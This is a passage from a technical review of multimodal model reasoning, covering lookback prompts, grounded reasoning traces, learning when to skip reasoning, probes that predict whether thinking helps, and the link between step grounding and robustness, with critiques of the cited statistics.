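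The trigger is therefore a list of words rather than a live measurement of uncertainty, though a version that measured perplexity as the model answered performed about the same.

| Qwen3-VL Thinking | Ordinary thinking | With lookback | With lookback and sampling | Tokens used with lookback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 67.0% | 69.7% | 73.0% | 57% of ordinary |
| 8B | 70.3% | 73.0% | 74.2% | 62% of ordinary |
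| 32B | 75.3% | 81.7% | 79.2% | 66% of ordinary |

(The paper's text gives a rise from 59.3% to 61.6% for the smallest model, but those are its scores on design questions only.)

These MMMU gains may be overstated, because Bi and colleagues collected the phrases from the same validation questions. On five other benchmarks, which are a better test, lookback alone added 1.2 to 5.2 points. None of these benchmarks changes the images or tasks in a controlled way, so the method's effect under distribution shift is unknown.

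It is also unclear why lookback works. An inserted "Looking back at the image" closely resembles the sentence that Shi and colleagues added to traces in their image-swap test, where most models continued as if the old image were still there. They found that such a sentence increased attention to the image only slightly, while a new user message increased it a lot. A weak reminder may still be enough for ordinary traces, which contain fewer errors than a trace about the wrong image. The gain could also come from shorter traces, although three methods that stop reasoning early or drop unpromising traces mostly scored below ordinary thinking. But that comparison may rest on far fewer than the test's 900 questions, because all nine of the methods' overall scores are multiples of one-thirtieth, which would be a strange coincidence on the full test.

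### Training the trace to follow the image

Other researchers train models to keep their reasoning tied to what the image shows. Tian and colleagues did this with a form of RL called VAPO, which raised average accuracy by 2.0 points over the previous best on mathematics (49.1% to 51.1%) and by 3.2 points on general tasks (59.9% to 63.1%). The share of attention on the image still fell as the reasoning grew longer, but more slowly, and accuracy no longer dropped towards the end.

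*Look at Where You Think* (2026) trains attention directly. In a high-resolution photograph with about 8,100 visual tokens, a small kite may cover only a handful. The encoder preserves the kite, but a few attention heads have to locate it, and they do this less well as the reasoning trace gets longer. Training those heads to focus on the object the trace is describing brought Qwen3.5-4B to 76.6% on fine-grained perception, 3.0 points above an RL method that also supervises attention, and made its reasoning shorter.

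A model can also write image locations into its reasoning trace, as in the short grounded traces that worked well on mazes. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on traces that give a point or box for each important object. The trained model did better on two counting and four spatial benchmarks than both the original model and a version trained on ordinary traces. On the spatial benchmarks, it matched and sometimes beat the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The comparison with ordinary traces is good evidence that the locations help, at least on these benchmarks.

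### Learning to skip the trace

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL models to decide for themselves whether to reason. The training has two stages:

- In the SFT stage, the model imitates traces and answers, but half of the traces, chosen at random, are empty. This teaches the model that an empty trace is allowed. For counting and geometry, the base model wrote the traces itself after seeing the correct answers.
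- In the RL stage, the model produces several responses to each question, some with a trace and some without, and GRPO rewards correct answers in the right format. There is no reward for being brief.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, four times with a reasoning trace and four times without. All four answers without a trace are right, but only two of those with a trace are. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong answer −1.73. The average advantage is therefore +0.58 without a trace and −0.58 with one, so the model learns to skip reasoning on questions like this.

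The first stage seems necessary. When Wang and colleagues used only a prompt to tell the model to skip reasoning on easy questions, it skipped reasoning twice on geometry problems and never on phone-navigation tasks.

On counting questions about simple 3D shapes, the selective 3-billion-parameter model scored 98.5% with an average of 28 tokens, while the version that always reasoned scored 93.5% with 227. The gain was larger on geometry, at 61% against 44% for the 7-billion-parameter model with 90% fewer tokens, but Wang and colleagues tested geometry on the same 1,000 problems they used for training. A model that had memorized the answers would also skip its reasoning and score well.

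Unlike most work on selective reasoning, this study includes shifted tests. For counting, it again uses Super-CLEVR, which has more varied objects. For the phone tasks, the models trained on general tasks and were then tested on using Google apps, shopping online and installing apps.

| Test | Starting model | RL, always reasoning | RL, selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, familiar (3B) | 64.0% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
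| Counting, Super-CLEVR (3B) | 57.3% | 51.9% | 62.8% |
| Phone actions, familiar (3B) | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Phone actions, new domains (3B) | 0% | 57% | 57% |
| Phone actions, familiar (7B) | 14% | 22% | 54% |
| Phone actions, new domains (7B) | 13% | 23% | 42% |

On Super-CLEVR, training the model to always reason made it worse than before training, while training it to reason selectively improved it. Relative robustness was 56% with constant reasoning and 64% with selective reasoning. Some of this difference probably comes from missing answers, since both published examples of the always-reasoning model's output stop before giving an answer. The number of questions is also unclear, because Wang and colleagues say they used 200, but none of the four published Super-CLEVR scores, including one for SFT alone, is possible with 200 questions.

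The phone tasks are better evidence that the model benefits from choosing when to reason. On the familiar tasks, the model trained with RL but no reasoning chose the right type of action 58% of the time, compared with 74% for both constant and selective reasoning. The selective 3-billion-parameter model also kept its accuracy in the new domains while writing about a quarter as much as the always-reasoning model. The large gains at 7 billion parameters are less convincing, because the always-reasoning model of that size did far worse than the 3-billion-parameter one and may have trained badly.

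These results don't show that the model recognized the shift. Wang and colleagues report how often it skipped reasoning during training, but not on the shifted tests. It skipped reasoning in both of their Super-CLEVR examples. A model that nearly always skips could get the same counting scores without making any useful choice about when to reason, and the counting comparison didn't include an RL version without reasoning traces.

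### Predicting whether thinking will help

Before a model starts reasoning, its internal activity may show whether reasoning is worthwhile. *Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?* (ICML 2026) tested this on InternVL and Qwen3-VL models. The researchers labelled each question by whether thinking improved accuracy and by the fewest tokens needed for a correct answer. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activations in the model's last layer. The probes often worked, and the signals were easier to read in Thinking models than in Instruct models.

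They also found two groups of attention heads that they could turn up or down. Heads in the lower layers controlled the length of the response, with little loss of accuracy. Adjusting heads in the higher layers changed the balance between perception and reasoning and raised accuracy by 5.3% in the best case. These results show that the heads affect the answer, which a successful probe alone would not show.

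A probe can predict well and still be of little use for choosing a mode. Let h be the percentage of questions that a model gets right only with thinking, and d the percentage it gets right only without. Compared with always thinking, a chooser gains

gain = d × (share of the d questions it answers directly) − h × (share of the h questions it answers directly)

Suppose h is 12 and d is 5. Compared with always leaving thinking on, a perfect chooser gains 5 points. One that picks the right mode for 80% of each group gains 4.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 points, and one that is right 70% of the time loses 0.1 points. A chooser therefore has to be quite accurate to improve the score, although a less accurate one could still save tokens.

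Instead of deciding in advance whether to reason, a model can start reasoning and stop at the right time. In *From Perception to Integration* (2026), a small detector stops the reasoning trace when the answer can already be read from the model's internal activity. This saved tokens and raised average accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks, partly by getting answers from traces that would otherwise have ended without one.

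Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, provide the best evidence on how much accuracy could improve by choosing a setting for each question. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models in four settings, combining few or many visual tokens with either a direct answer or a vote over five reasoning traces. The table shows Qwen3-VL's accuracy. The last column counts a question as correct if any of the four settings got it right.

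| Questions | Direct | More visual tokens | Reasoning | Both | Any setting right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an object present? (BEAF) | 84.1% | 86.5% | 79.7% | 81.6% | 91.0% |
| Small objects in large photographs (V*) | 59.2% | 82.7% | 58.1% | 82.7% | 89.5% |
| Edited animals and objects | 4.2% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 10.8% | 18.7% |
| Geometry (MathVerse) | 54.1% | 56.2% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 88.1% |

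Choosing the best setting for each question would improve on the best single setting by less than the 4 to 13 points the last column suggests, because four attempts also give a model four chances to guess correctly.

Ding and colleagues used two tests to choose a setting. They asked the model to draw a box around each relevant object, and gave it more visual tokens if the boxes were wrong. They also replaced the image with a correct description, and turned reasoning on if the model still answered wrongly. This method came close to but did not exceed the accuracy of the best single setting, in most cases with about half the tokens or fewer. It also needed annotated objects or correct descriptions to check the model's responses, which nobody has for a new image in ordinary use. The most useful setting depended mostly on the type of task.

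The edited pictures, such as a pig with an extra leg, are the closest to a distribution shift. Qwen3-VL drew the right number of boxes in 28.6% of them but gave the right count in only 4.2%. When a sentence stated the count, the model answered every question correctly. It often located the extra leg and then gave the usual number, a failure that neither a better encoder nor a longer reasoning trace directly addresses. Putting the model's own boxes into the prompt before the question helped when the boxes were right, much as marked regions helped models with medical scans.

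### Does a grounded trace predict robustness?

If reasoning fails under a shift because it loses touch with the image, then models with better-grounded traces should be more robust. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness*, report exactly this. They had eight models explain their steps while answering questions about videos, navigating buildings and carrying out household tasks. Object detectors and similar tools then checked each visual claim. For a trace of N steps, the Step Grounding Rate is

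SGR = (1/N) × Σᵢ (verified claims in step i / all claims in step i)

If a step mentions a red chair and a blue table but only the chair is there, the step scores 0.5. The shifted tests had new actions and kinds of object, unseen houses, or new recipes. Across eight models and three benchmarks, SGR on familiar data correlated with the share of accuracy that models kept on the shifted tests (r = 0.83).

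The 24 data points are not independent, because each model appears three times. GPT-4o has the highest SGR on all three benchmarks, and CLIP-ViL, a much smaller and older model, has the lowest. Rahman and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.91 for the correlation. With eight independent models, the standard formula gives roughly 0.30 to 0.97. They also report r = 0.78 among five models of about 7 billion parameters, but with only five independent models, the interval for that correlation would include zero.

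General ability is a bigger problem. Accuracy and SGR rank the eight models in exactly the same order on every benchmark. The correlations below, calculated from the published scores, show how well each predicts relative robustness:

| Predictor | Videos | Navigation | Household tasks | All 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

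(These are higher than the published correlations for SGR, which are 0.81 to 0.85 on the separate benchmarks, so Rahman and colleagues must have calculated theirs differently.)

Within each benchmark, ordinary accuracy predicts robustness as well as SGR does. Accuracy looks like a much worse predictor when the benchmarks are combined, but only because household tasks are harder than video questions while the models keep a similar share of their accuracy on both. Rahman and colleagues still find a correlation of 0.68 between SGR and robustness after controlling for accuracy. If they used the combined data, this control would be too weak to remove differences in general ability.

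They also say that in every pair of models with accuracy within one point, the model with the higher SGR lost less under the shift. But in their own results, InternVL2-7B and Video-LLaVA are within a point of each other on all three benchmarks, and InternVL2-7B has the higher SGR each time but also the larger drop.

The hypothesis may still be right, but these data can't separate the effect of good grounding from the effect of being a better model overall. A much stronger test would be to train two copies of the same model to equal accuracy, rewarding only one copy for grounded steps.

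### Can a model recognize when to switch?

There is no good evidence yet that a model can recognize an unfamiliar image or task and correctly choose whether to reason or answer directly. Models can learn to skip unnecessary reasoning on familiar kinds of question, and their activations carry some information about whether reasoning will help. But a probe trained to predict this from activations on familiar images may fail on unfamiliar ones, because the activations change too.

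To decide when to reason, a model has to predict whether reasoning will help. Recognizing that an input is out-of-distribution is not enough, because a larger maze and an unfamiliar type of scan both are, yet written reasoning can help with the maze and often does harm with the scan. The type of question may also mislead the model. It could learn that reasoning helps with charts, which is true of clean charts, and then keep reasoning about blurred ones, where it barely helps.

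A convincing experiment would use models of two or more sizes, each able to answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Researchers would run each question many times in each mode, with enough tokens to finish, and train the chooser only on ordinary images. They would then freeze the chooser and test it on several shifts, including some where reasoning helps and some where it harms. Each shifted image would have an ordinary version with the same question, so that the chooser could not succeed by reading the question alone.

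The main result would be the share of the possible improvement that the chooser achieves:

C = (accuracy of chooser − accuracy of better single mode) / (accuracy of best choice per question − accuracy of better single mode)

The researchers would select the better mode for each question from half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that lucky guesses don't inflate the best choice. If always thinking scores 70%, direct answering 66% and the best choice 76%, a chooser at 73% has a C of 50%. They should also compare the chooser with one that sees only the question and with one that picks thinking equally often but at random. If C is clearly above zero on shifts absent from the chooser's training, and the chooser beats both of these alternatives, that would show that the model can use the image to decide when to reason.
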